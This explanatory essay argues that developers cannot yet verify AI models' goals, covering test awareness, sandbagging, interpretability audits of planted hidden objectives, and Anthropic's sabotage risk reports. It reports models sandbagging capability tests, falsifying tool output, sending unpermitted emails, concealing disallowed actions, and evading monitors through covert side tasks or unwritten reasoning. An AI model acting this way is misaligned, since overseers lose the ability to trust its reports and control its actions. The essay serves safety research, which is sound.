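# Developers' Admissions That AI Alignment Cannot Yet Be Verified, and Why Regulation Measures Dangerous Capabilities Instead

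## What it would take to verify a model's goals

An AI model is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching and in situations that its training did not cover. Verifying alignment means producing evidence strong enough to justify confidence that a particular model is aligned. Leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have said publicly that they cannot yet do this. Most laws for such models focus instead on whether a model could help a person carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. Few set out what follows when nobody can confirm the model's own goals.

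### Training in place of programming

Programmers write each behaviour of ordinary software by hand, so a reader of the code can usually find the line responsible for it. A modern AI model instead acquires its behaviour through training, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes. A model is a network of connected units, and each connection has a numerical strength, or weight. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. When it makes a mistake, such as predicting the wrong next word, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. In post-training, developers reward the outputs they like and penalise the ones they dislike, which changes the weights further. The result is a file of billions or trillions of numbers.

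The developer can read every one of those numbers but cannot read a goal from any of them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses his co-founder Chris Olah's description of these systems as "grown more than they are built". "Goal" here means a stable tendency to steer towards some outcome, whether or not the model has experiences.

Training can go wrong without anyone noticing. Sometimes the reward is a poor stand-in for what the developer wanted. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues recount, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human judges that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. In other cases the reward is fine but the model learns the wrong goal from it. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, always putting the coin in the same place. When they moved the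 coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Collecting the coin and going to that spot had required exactly the same behaviour during training, so the researchers could not have determined from training scores which goal the agent had learned.

### Alignment, misuse, capability and propensity

Suppose a small company uses an AI model to pay its bills. The model can read invoices, edit the ledger and send money. Its capabilities are the things it can do when it tries or when someone makes it try, including falsifying the ledger. Its propensities are what it tends to do when it has the choice. If an employee tells it to invent an invoice from a nonexistent supplier and it complies, that is misuse, because a person has used the model to do harm. If the manager asks it to keep March spending under budget and it quietly moves three invoices into April, that is misalignment, the pursuit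 of ends, or the use of means, that the developers did not intend. An aligned model would report that spending will exceed the budget, and would do so as reliably in a month without an audit as in a month with one.

The model's ability to edit the ledger is the same throughout. An examiner who measured only that ability would learn how much damage the model could do, but very little about whether it was likely to do any.

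In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) distinguish misuse, where the user is the adversary, from misalignment, where the AI system is. They also describe mistakes, where there is no adversary, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. They count harm as misalignment only if the system causes it "knowingly", though they use the word very broadly. For misalignment, Bengio and colleagues require only a propensity that conflicts with human intentions, values or norms, and they point out that developers, users and society may intend different things.

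Engineers have a settled meaning for "verification". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, 2026) defines it in its glossary as giving justifications or guarantees that a system meets its specification. This definition is hard to apply to a model's goals because nobody has a complete specification of "what the users intend", and the model would have to meet that specification even in situations that no tester has thought of.

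### Proving presence and proving absence

One success is enough to show that a model has a capability. If a model breaks into a test server once, it has shown that it can, regardless of what it did on its other attempts. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound, meaning that the model can do at least this much.

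Good test results cannot establish that a model has no hidden goal, meaning an aim that it acts on in some circumstances but not in the ones where people have looked. A model that falsified a ledger only when the sum was large and the auditor was away might still produce a hundred months of honest bookkeeping. Researchers set traps called honeypots, in which a model seems able to do harm undetected. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a honeypot can expose a misaligned model but can never give robust evidence that a model is aligned. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) rate behavioural tests as sufficient to show that a capability is present, but insufficient to show that hidden objectives or deception are absent, because a model that hides them during testing leaves the same record as a model without them.

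All safety testing generalises from a few cases to many. Regulators crash a handful of cars and license millions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works for cars because physics covers the untested cases. A car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h will also protect them at lower speeds, where the forces are smaller. Deep learning has no such theory. The paper gives the example of a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in the test contains the word "help" and no safe one does, a model can score perfectly, without any deceit, by reacting to that word, and then answer a child who asks for "instructions for building a bomb". The paper concludes that a benchmark of any size leaves future behaviour unknown. That seems too strong for everyday reliability, since experience in use can show how well scores carry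 over. But if a goal surfaces rarely and does serious harm when it does, that experience may come too late.

Failing to find a capability is also weaker evidence than finding one. In a 2024 case described by Barnett and Thiergart, testers found that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could exploit 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw, in a benchmark. Another team gave the same model better tools and working procedures, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do is a claim about a test set-up unless it explains how the testers drew out the capability. A model may also hold back, which researchers call sandbagging. In some experiments that Bengio and colleagues cite, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after reading that high scores would trigger restrictions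 on their deployment.

Still, it is harder to show that a model has no hidden goals than to show that it lacks a dangerous capability. When the concern is misuse, testers need only be better than human attackers at getting dangerous capabilities out of the model. They can give themselves advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart think current tests fall short of this standard, but they accept that testers could meet it in principle. Testers searching for hidden goals have no such standard, because they are up against whatever the model itself can do.

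### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a passed test is worth. The figures here are invented. Say there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that an aligned model passes a certain test 99% of the time. A misaligned model passes it 30% of the time. After one pass, the probability of a hidden goal is

(0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 0.033,

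or about 3.3%. That is a useful test. Now let the misaligned model recognise the test and behave well for its duration, so that it passes 97% of the time. The same sum gives about 9.8%, and the pass has taught the tester almost nothing.

| How often a misaligned model passes | Chance of a hidden goal after one pass | After five independent passes | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (never recognises the test) | 3.3% | 0.03% | 89% |
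| 63.5% (recognises it half the time) | 6.7% | 1.2% | 80% |
| 97% (always recognises it) | 9.8% | 9.1% | 25% |
| 99% (same as an aligned model) | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The starting figure of 10% is open to dispute, but the second test is weak whatever the starting figure. Someone who starts at 50% ends at 23% after a pass on the first test and at 49% after a pass on the second. The size of the shift depends on the ratio between the two pass rates. On the second test these rates are nearly equal, so it takes about 59 independent passes to shift the odds as far as a single pass on the first. Assuming independence is optimistic, since a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others built on the same plan. Failures are also weaker evidence, because the rare failure of a model that recognises the test is hard to distinguish from an aligned model's occasional slip.

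Santos-Grueiro (2026) formally analyzes the case in the bottom row in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. Two hypotheses about a model's goals are indistinguishable under a set of tests if they predict the same distribution of results. Santos-Grueiro proves that, when a model can detect signs of a test and is flexible enough to act on them, good results show only that it belongs to the class of models that behave well under those tests, of which the aligned model is just one. To show that a model can detect and act on such signs, Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning on a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. The fine-tuned model complied perfectly when the prompt explicitly indicated an evaluation, and less dependably when the prompt only implied one. The theorem assumes that the model has both abilities, and tests remain useful because they still catch failures and show how a model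 behaves under the conditions tested.

### Test awareness

How close real models come to the lower rows depends on test awareness (mostly called evaluation awareness by researchers), a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It need not involve strategy. Santos-Grueiro's definition covers any model whose behaviour depends on a signal that correlates with the test, including one that has merely adapted too closely to the look of test questions.

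*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well twelve models can tell tests from real use. The team, which included researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model then sorted the records by answering a handful of closed questions about each one. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each commercial family the newest did best. The study did not examine whether models try to make this distinction unprompted and act on their conclusion.

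The evidence conflicts on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers added remarks about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or deleted them. In one experiment, this changed how often the model took covert actions. In another, on openly downloadable models, it had at most a small effect on their answers. A possible explanation is that a model still recognises the test after the remark is deleted. Li and colleagues note that a model may also behave worse in a test because it has detected that nothing in the simulation has real consequences, so a bad result may not show how it would behave outside the test.

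Developers and testers already discount results when a model seems to recognise that it is being tested. In October 2025 Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios meant to elicit blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, and Anthropic wrote that it did not trust the results to represent real behaviour (quoted in Willison 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that refused to issue an alignment assessment for the same reason. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model showed significant rates of test awareness and did not always put that awareness into words.

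OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how hard such results are to interpret. In a simulation built on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also wrote much more often than Sol about being tested, according to the news site Transformer, and the independent evaluator Apollo Research concluded that this limited what its own tests could show. Either better alignment or better recognition of tests would reduce the number of flags. The system card, the safety document that OpenAI published with the model, lists test awareness among the limitations of its alignment results.

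### Behaviour, written reasoning and internal activity

Behaviour is the easiest evidence to obtain. Testers set tasks and watch what the model does, and developers can keep watching once customers are using it. A single clear case of sabotage, in conditions the model took to be real, would be strong evidence of misalignment. A clean record could also be meaningful evidence of alignment if the model could not tell the test from ordinary work (top row of the table).

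Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text could in principle reveal the intention behind a harmless-looking act, as when the bookkeeping model writes that the auditors will look only at March. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a passage that OpenAI's o3 model wrote during a test: "Should we purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed?" But a model can recognise a test or pursue an aim without writing about it, so the absence of such passages is only weak evidence that the model is doing neither.

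Interpretability research looks inside the network and tries to explain behaviour from a model's internal computations. Of these approaches, only this one could in principle distinguish two models whose observed behaviour and written reasoning are identical, because if the models would act differently in other situations, their weights must differ. One simple method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the network's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it examined. Finding a goal is much harder, because researchers do not know beforehand what it would look like. Outside checkers also seldom have the access that such work requires, a shortfall that Seth and Sankarapu call the audit gap.

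### "Not verified", "misaligned" and "not understood"

Unlike calling a model misaligned, calling its alignment unverified is a claim about the evidence, and the model may be perfectly well aligned. In the worked example, the model that passes the weak test has about a 90% probability of having no hidden goal, but its alignment is still unverified. Seth and Sankarapu write that "fragility is not falsehood", where a "fragile" safety claim is one that goes beyond its evidence.

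Verification does not require full understanding if the tests are trustworthy. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose workings nobody can fully explain, because trials have shown what the drugs do in patients. AI models are harder to verify because their ability to recognise tests weakens the evidence from behaviour, and their internals are too poorly understood to provide much evidence instead. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. When a developer says it cannot rule out hidden goals in its model, it is reporting that kind of gap in the evidence, not that it has found a hidden goal.

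## Anthropic's chief executive on not understanding AI models

In April 2025 Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *The Urgency of Interpretability* on his own website. He argued that a model's goals are hard to check because the network itself is opaque, and that interpretability research could overcome this difficulty. Anthropic wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

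### What opacity prevents

Amodei says that developers choose a model's architecture, the broad type of data it is trained on and its learning algorithm, but cannot explain the mechanism that results. When a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it chose one word over another, or why it occasionally makes a mistake when it is usually accurate. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) likewise states that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms a model learns from it.

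To be sure that a model will never do a certain thing, a developer would have to know which internal mechanisms drive its choices and work out what those mechanisms would do in situations nobody has tried. Models might take harmful actions that nobody intended, and Amodei writes that developers "struggle to rule them out" because they lack this knowledge. He says the way models are trained makes it possible for them to develop an inclination to deceive people or seek power, but he does not say that this is likely.

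Because AI models are opaque, no one can confirm the danger either. Researchers cannot catch a model thinking deceitfully, so the case for worry rests on theoretical arguments. Some people find these arguments compelling and others find them laughable, and Amodei sympathises with both groups.

Anthropic tests its models by talking to them, but Amodei calls a model's external behaviour unreliable evidence of whether it is deceitful. He compares this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, where the answer may be worth something, but not much. His criticism applies to testing for deceit, not ability.

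One part of the essay is out of date. In April 2025 Amodei saw no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world conditions, only experiments with somewhat artificial training and some behaviour that resembled cheating on a test. By December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team had real incidents to investigate. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions cyber exploits that Claude and other AI systems directed at real people and systems, and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. So AI systems do conceal their actions outside the laboratory, but it is still unknown whether any model has the general intent to gain power that Amodei had in mind.

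### Features and circuits

Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of revealing a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie. The methods behind this hope start with the neuron, a unit of the network that produces one number, its activation, for each piece of input. In early image models, researchers found neurons that responded to recognisable things. One responded to cars, partly by combining signals from neurons that responded to wheels.

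Language models looked much less orderly. A few neurons had a clear meaning, but most seemed to respond to unrelated words and ideas. Anthropic attributed this to superposition, in which a network can hold more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept as a pattern across several neurons.

Two neurons and three concepts can show how this works. Each concept is a pair of activations, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, they are evenly spaced around a circle. The first neuron's activation is −0.5 for both B and C, so it can't be used alone to tell them apart. You can check for a concept by multiplying the observed pair by that concept's pair, number by number, and adding the results. If only A is present, the check gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so A stands out. If all three are present, the arrows cancel to (0, 0), and the pair no longer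 shows which concepts are there. The arrangement therefore works as long as few concepts are active at once. This is usually true of text, since a page about tax law, for example, has nothing to do with most other subjects.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It is a second network that learns from the first one's activations. It converts a list of activations, x, into a much longer list, f, and then rebuilds x from f. Training minimises

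‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises non-zero entries in f, so that only a few are active for any one input, and λ sets the balance between the two. Each entry in f is a candidate concept, which researchers call a feature. They, or an AI system working for them, then look at the texts that activate it and give it a name. One feature that Amodei mentions stood for music genres that express discontent.

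Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On that estimate, the researchers had found perhaps 3%, and nobody knows whether the features that matter for deceit are among them.

A feature shows that a concept is active but not what the model does with it. Researchers study that by tracing circuits, which are groups of features that act on one another. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together trigger "Austin". By April 2025 researchers had traced a small number of circuits by hand, but Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

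His condition is that developers keep the scan separate from training, like an exam paper that students have not seen. If they train a model until its scan comes out clean, they may only have taught it to produce clean scans, and the result is no longer independent evidence. Even if they never train on the scan directly, adjusting the training after each reading gradually makes the scan less reliable as evidence.

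### Finding a flaw that someone planted

The essay's main evidence that such methods can find a misaligned objective is an exercise in which a red team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several blue teams tried to identify it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described the experiment in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Their model was a reward hacker, meaning it pursued high scores in ways its trainers would not want, and they had trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated without knowing the objective. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues.

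Seth and Sankarapu say that the teams with interpretability tools did materially better than the team that had no access to the data. But this comparison cannot separate the value of the tools from the value of the data, and four teams is a very small sample. Amodei says only that some of the teams used interpretability productively.

Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, ran a much larger version. They made 56 models from an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of fourteen hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They then trained the models not to confess. An AI agent replaced the human teams, using a different tool in each set of trials. In each trial, it questioned a model and then made up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The trial counted as a success if any guess was right.

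With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of trials. The best tool raised that to 58% without looking inside the model. A helper model wrote various text openings, and the model under investigation continued them outside the usual chat format. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but they did help in some cases. On one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from one run in sixteen to eight, while two tools that used only prompts reached fifteen.

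How the researchers hid the behaviour mattered at least as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of trials on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The researchers had taught those models the behaviour through example conversations instead of documents describing it, and had directly penalised them for confessing. Nobody knows which type a naturally misaligned model would resemble.

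A misaligned goal that formed over the whole of training might not resemble any of the benchmark's hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a short bout of extra training changes a small part of a network that is fairly easy to interpret. A goal formed over the whole of training could be spread much more widely. The agent also knew that there was something to find. Because all 56 models had a hidden behaviour, the benchmark cannot show how often an auditor would wrongly accuse a model that has none, or when an auditor who has found nothing can reasonably stop. False accusations are a real possibility, because one tool, which adjusts a model's activations to make it more honest, often led models to report misalignment they did not have.

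Investigators also have to think of the right question. In one case, a model cheated at programming by hard-coding the answers to tests, and the sparse autoencoder found features about the format of programming-contest problems. The agent saw this evidence but still asked generic questions about puzzles. The original success of three teams out of four therefore shows that people can find one kind of planted flaw, but it does not establish a 75% detection rate for flaws that nobody planted.

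### Disclosure instead of mandatory scans

Amodei thought it basically unacceptable for humanity to be "totally ignorant" of how very powerful systems work, but he opposed governments requiring companies to scan their models, "at least at this stage". He thought the practice was too undeveloped and that it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". In June 2026 he proposed mandatory testing.

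In the 2025 essay he favoured light disclosure rules that would require companies to publish their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He expected companies to learn from one another, and the public to see which of them behaved more responsibly. Such rules would reveal whether a company had looked inside its model, but would not specify what should happen if the company still could not identify the model's goals.

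Amodei also proposed restricting exports of advanced chips to China. He thought that well-enforced controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to make interpretability more solid before building the most powerful systems. But in a footnote he doubted that even companies within democratic countries would slow down, given the money at stake, without truly compelling evidence of danger. He added that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. Companies may therefore not give interpretability research the time it needs until it has already succeeded.

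### The 2027 target in December 2026

The 2027 target was Anthropic's own goal. Amodei's forecast was more cautious. He said he would "bet strongly" on a sophisticated and reliable MRI for AI within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035.

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey reports that over the year to late 2026 the team moved towards work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind had announced a similar shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards direct work on safety problems.

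Anthropic's team has made better progress in translating internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a model together. One turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. If the rebuilt version is close, the description must have carried much of the information. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic now monitors its models in use with tools that translate activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic has therefore not reached its goal of reliably detecting most model problems, since a method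 that did so would surely be reliable enough for that role.

The need for such tools has grown. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's.

Networks may be less tangled than Amodei supposed, though this is disputed. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped produce the original evidence for superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, Cammarata included, had misread it. The best-known example was a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. In a preliminary audit of a language model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata's team estimated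 that about 90% of neurons had one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis, and the essay's percentages depend on what counts as one job.

Some later evidence supports it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models given extra training, though neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

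Understanding a model's parts is not enough to understand the whole, however. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), by colleagues of Cammarata, describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter for any one word or word fragment. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), tested this on 23 open models by switching off the weaker neurons until predictions began to suffer. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

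The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes harsher critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings. That figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because naming a part is much easier than explaining what thousands of parts do together. Someone who knew the job of every neuron in a bookkeeping model would still have to work out how the neurons would act together when the auditor was away.

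### Drugs, people and models

Perhaps nobody needs to understand how AI models work to use them safely. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Princeton, told VentureBeat in 2025 that interpretability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. Many effective safeguards, such as filters on a model's answers, do not require examining the model's internals. Kapoor also warned against what researchers call the "fallacy of inscrutability", the belief that people cannot responsibly use or regulate a system unless they fully understand its internals. Society judges most technologies by whether they perform reliably under real conditions.

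Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, which supports this view and makes it hard to accept Amodei's description of the current lack of understanding of AI as "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology." Employers also trust employees with company accounts without scanning their brains.

The obvious reply is that a model, unlike a drug, might behave differently because it is being tested. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model believed it was in a test and did not say so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which estimates the danger from its models, lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. This is a reason to discount good test results, but experiments conflict on how far recognising a test changes behaviour, so it is still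 unknown how much to discount them.

Drug trials also have a version of this problem. Patients who know they are taking a new drug may report feeling better for that reason alone, so researchers conceal who is getting it. The equivalent for AI would be a test that a model cannot distinguish from real work. Current tests fall short of that, but nothing suggests better ones are impossible.

The comparison with people holds up better against the reply, because people also behave differently when they are observed. Job candidates are on their best behaviour in interviews, so employers don't rely on the interview alone. They require second signatures, limit what one person can spend and call in auditors. They can also rely on criminal law and long experience of what tempts people. This supports Kapoor's emphasis on the safeguards around a model. Trust in people whose motives are unknown has always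 come with controls, so a government that cannot verify a model's goals might reasonably ask which controls are in place.

Those controls also have limits. A filter can block instructions for a weapon because the harm is visible in the text, but it is much less useful against a bookkeeping model whose false entries look like all the others. Such a model could also do more damage than a dishonest clerk, who works for one firm, because thousands of firms may be running copies with the same flaw.

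## Anthropic's published estimates of misalignment risk

Anthropic cannot read its models' goals, but since October 2025 it has published a series of written arguments that the danger from those goals is small. An employer who cannot read a clerk's mind might argue in a similar way for trusting the clerk with the company accounts, because earlier clerks with the same training were honest, this one passed every check, and this one is probably too clumsy to have hidden a theft.

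### The pilot and METR's review

The first argument, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), was a practice run on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's policy required a written case about misaligned goals for any future model that passed a certain capability threshold, and no developer was known to have completed one. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues called theirs a risk report instead of a safety case because they described the level of risk they found and did not argue that it met a level fixed in advance.

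The risk is sabotage, in which a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. Bowman and colleagues concluded that this risk was very low but not completely negligible. They were moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without getting caught.

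METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and an internal team at Anthropic reviewed the pilot. Both saw evidence that Anthropic left out of the public version and commented over several rounds of revision. Bowman and colleagues report that METR accepted the rating but doubted some of the reasoning and evidence behind it. They largely agreed with METR, though they did not endorse every concern and thought that more time could have settled some of the disagreements. METR's agreement on the rating is reassuring about Opus 4. It is less useful for later models, because Anthropic reuses the reasoning each time and METR doubted some of it.

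METR was more critical of a later document, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic rated the risk from AI that automates scientific research as very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. This finding does not cover Anthropic's argument about sabotage, but it shows that an outside reviewer with access to unpublished material can challenge a reassuring rating.

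### The argument about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* gives the fullest version of the sabotage argument. It covers Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic had promised such a report for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on difficult and subjective judgements about whether each had crossed the threshold. The report again rated the risk "very low but not negligible".

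Anthropic focuses on what it calls dangerous coherent misaligned goals. A model with such a goal would pursue it across many ordinary situations and take opportunities to keep it hidden. Anthropic makes three claims, none of which it considers sufficient alone: its training is unlikely to produce such a model, its tests found no sign of one, and Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.

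These claims correspond to the three quantities in the worked example of Bayes' rule. What Anthropic knows about its training sets the starting probability of a hidden goal. The clean assessment corresponds to the passed test. The model's ability to hide determines how often a misaligned model would pass, and therefore how strongly a pass counts as evidence of alignment. Anthropic describes all three in words and doesn't give probabilities.

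### Earlier models and training

Anthropic's first evidence about training comes from its earlier models. Very large numbers of people had used Opus 4.5 and its predecessors, sometimes for high-stakes work, and researchers inside and outside the company had searched the models for misaligned goals. Nobody had reported serious warning signs. Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to these models in training and ability that a dramatic change in its goals was unlikely.

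Anthropic also examined whether its training might reward power-seeking. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks in artificial environments and earns rewards for success. If gaining power or resources helped it succeed, it might learn to seek them elsewhere. Anthropic tried to keep its environments too narrow to teach this, but had no precise definition of "narrow". It therefore gave Opus 4.5 the code for each environment and asked it to score, from 0 to 100, how far the environment might encourage power-seeking. No environment scored above 18, though the scoring failed to run in a few cases. The scores quantify the researchers' intuition, but they are based on another model's judgment.

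Anthropic's researchers had also tried to produce misaligned models on purpose and found it hard to make the misalignment subtle. Models trained to lie about certain subjects usually admitted it when pressed. However, those experiments used weaker models than Opus 4.6, and failing to produce subtle misalignment deliberately is only modest evidence that it will not arise by accident.

The argument from experience would fail if a misaligned model behaved perfectly for months after release to avoid exposure. Anthropic accepts that good behaviour would then be insufficient evidence of alignment, but thinks it very unlikely that any current model would behave this way without the problem first appearing in earlier models that hid it less well. An attacker who tampered with the training data could also change a model's goals abruptly. And the argument covers only small steps from one model to the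 next. Anthropic would reconsider it for a successor with at least five times as much reinforcement learning, or with pre-training gains equivalent to five times the computation.

### What the alignment assessment found

The assessment of Opus 4.6 combined simulated scenarios, interpretability work, outside testing and records of early use. It found a good deal of bad behaviour. The model sometimes sent emails without permission in order to finish a task, or falsified the output of tools that had failed. In tests where it operated a computer through the screen, it knowingly gave small amounts of help to efforts to develop chemical weapons.

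Anthropic attributes the model's unrequested actions mostly to overeagerness, since a simple drive to complete assigned tasks would explain them. It therefore rules out dangerous coherent goals "with high but not perfect confidence". The explanation fits the incidents, but the same incidents would occur if an overeager model also had a second aim that it acted on only in rare circumstances.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks examining Opus 4.6. The company thinks they would probably have caught a misaligned goal that was active in many kinds of situation, but probably not one confined to situations they did not study. It concedes that it knows of no way to fully rule out this narrower kind of misalignment, which it calls context-dependent. In the rest of its argument, it assumes that Opus 4.6 may be misaligned in this way.

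A model's awareness that it is being tested could undermine the whole assessment, and Anthropic calls this its biggest challenge in this work. To reduce the problem, its researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test, built scenarios from real company work and relied heavily on records of actual use. They judged the remaining risk acceptable "at the current level of capability".

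### Whether the model could hide its goals

Anthropic admits that it does not understand its models' internal states well enough to rule out deception by examining a model in isolation. Instead, it argues that Opus 4.6 is not good enough at deception to have escaped detection in the assessment.

Some of the evidence is that Opus 4.6 made mistakes with dates, ignored tools it could have used and accidentally deleted files, even on the kinds of task Anthropic had trained it on most. A model that unreliable would probably reveal a secret somewhere in a very large number of monitored conversations.

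Anthropic also measured covert ability directly with SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model is told to complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on its main one. Opus 4.6 succeeded unnoticed 18% of the time when it wrote out reasoning that a monitor could read, and 16% of the time without written reasoning. If each attempt were independent, the chance of succeeding unnoticed five times in a row at the 18% rate would be about one in 5,000. A model that needed only one success and could choose when to try would have much better odds. A second test, of whether the model could misbehave too rarely for testers to notice, went so badly that Anthropic had no confidence in the results.

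Anthropic then considered whether the model could plan without revealing the plan in its written reasoning. The model did just as well on mathematics problems when researchers replaced its written reasoning with a paraphrase, which suggests that the original wording carried no hidden code. Without written reasoning, it could solve about half of the problems that take a person 2.4 minutes, or 3.3 minutes if researchers repeated the problem five times in the prompt. The model would therefore have to write out long and intricate plans in text that a monitor can read. Anthropic does not trust this text to be complete, since models often leave out what influenced them.

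Finally, Anthropic had tested its auditing methods on models with planted flaws. An automated auditor found seven of ten odd behaviours in one exercise, and auditors identified every misaligned model in the others. As with the earlier experiments on hidden objectives, these results may not carry over to a goal that nobody planted.

Anthropic lists findings that would make it doubt this part of the argument:

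- a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena
- a technique that halves the model's failure rate on such tests
- a gain in reasoning equal to three months of progress at the early-2025 rate
- a new way of reasoning that takes place largely outside readable text
- an experiment in which a deliberately misaligned model gets past all the auditing methods and can still do serious harm

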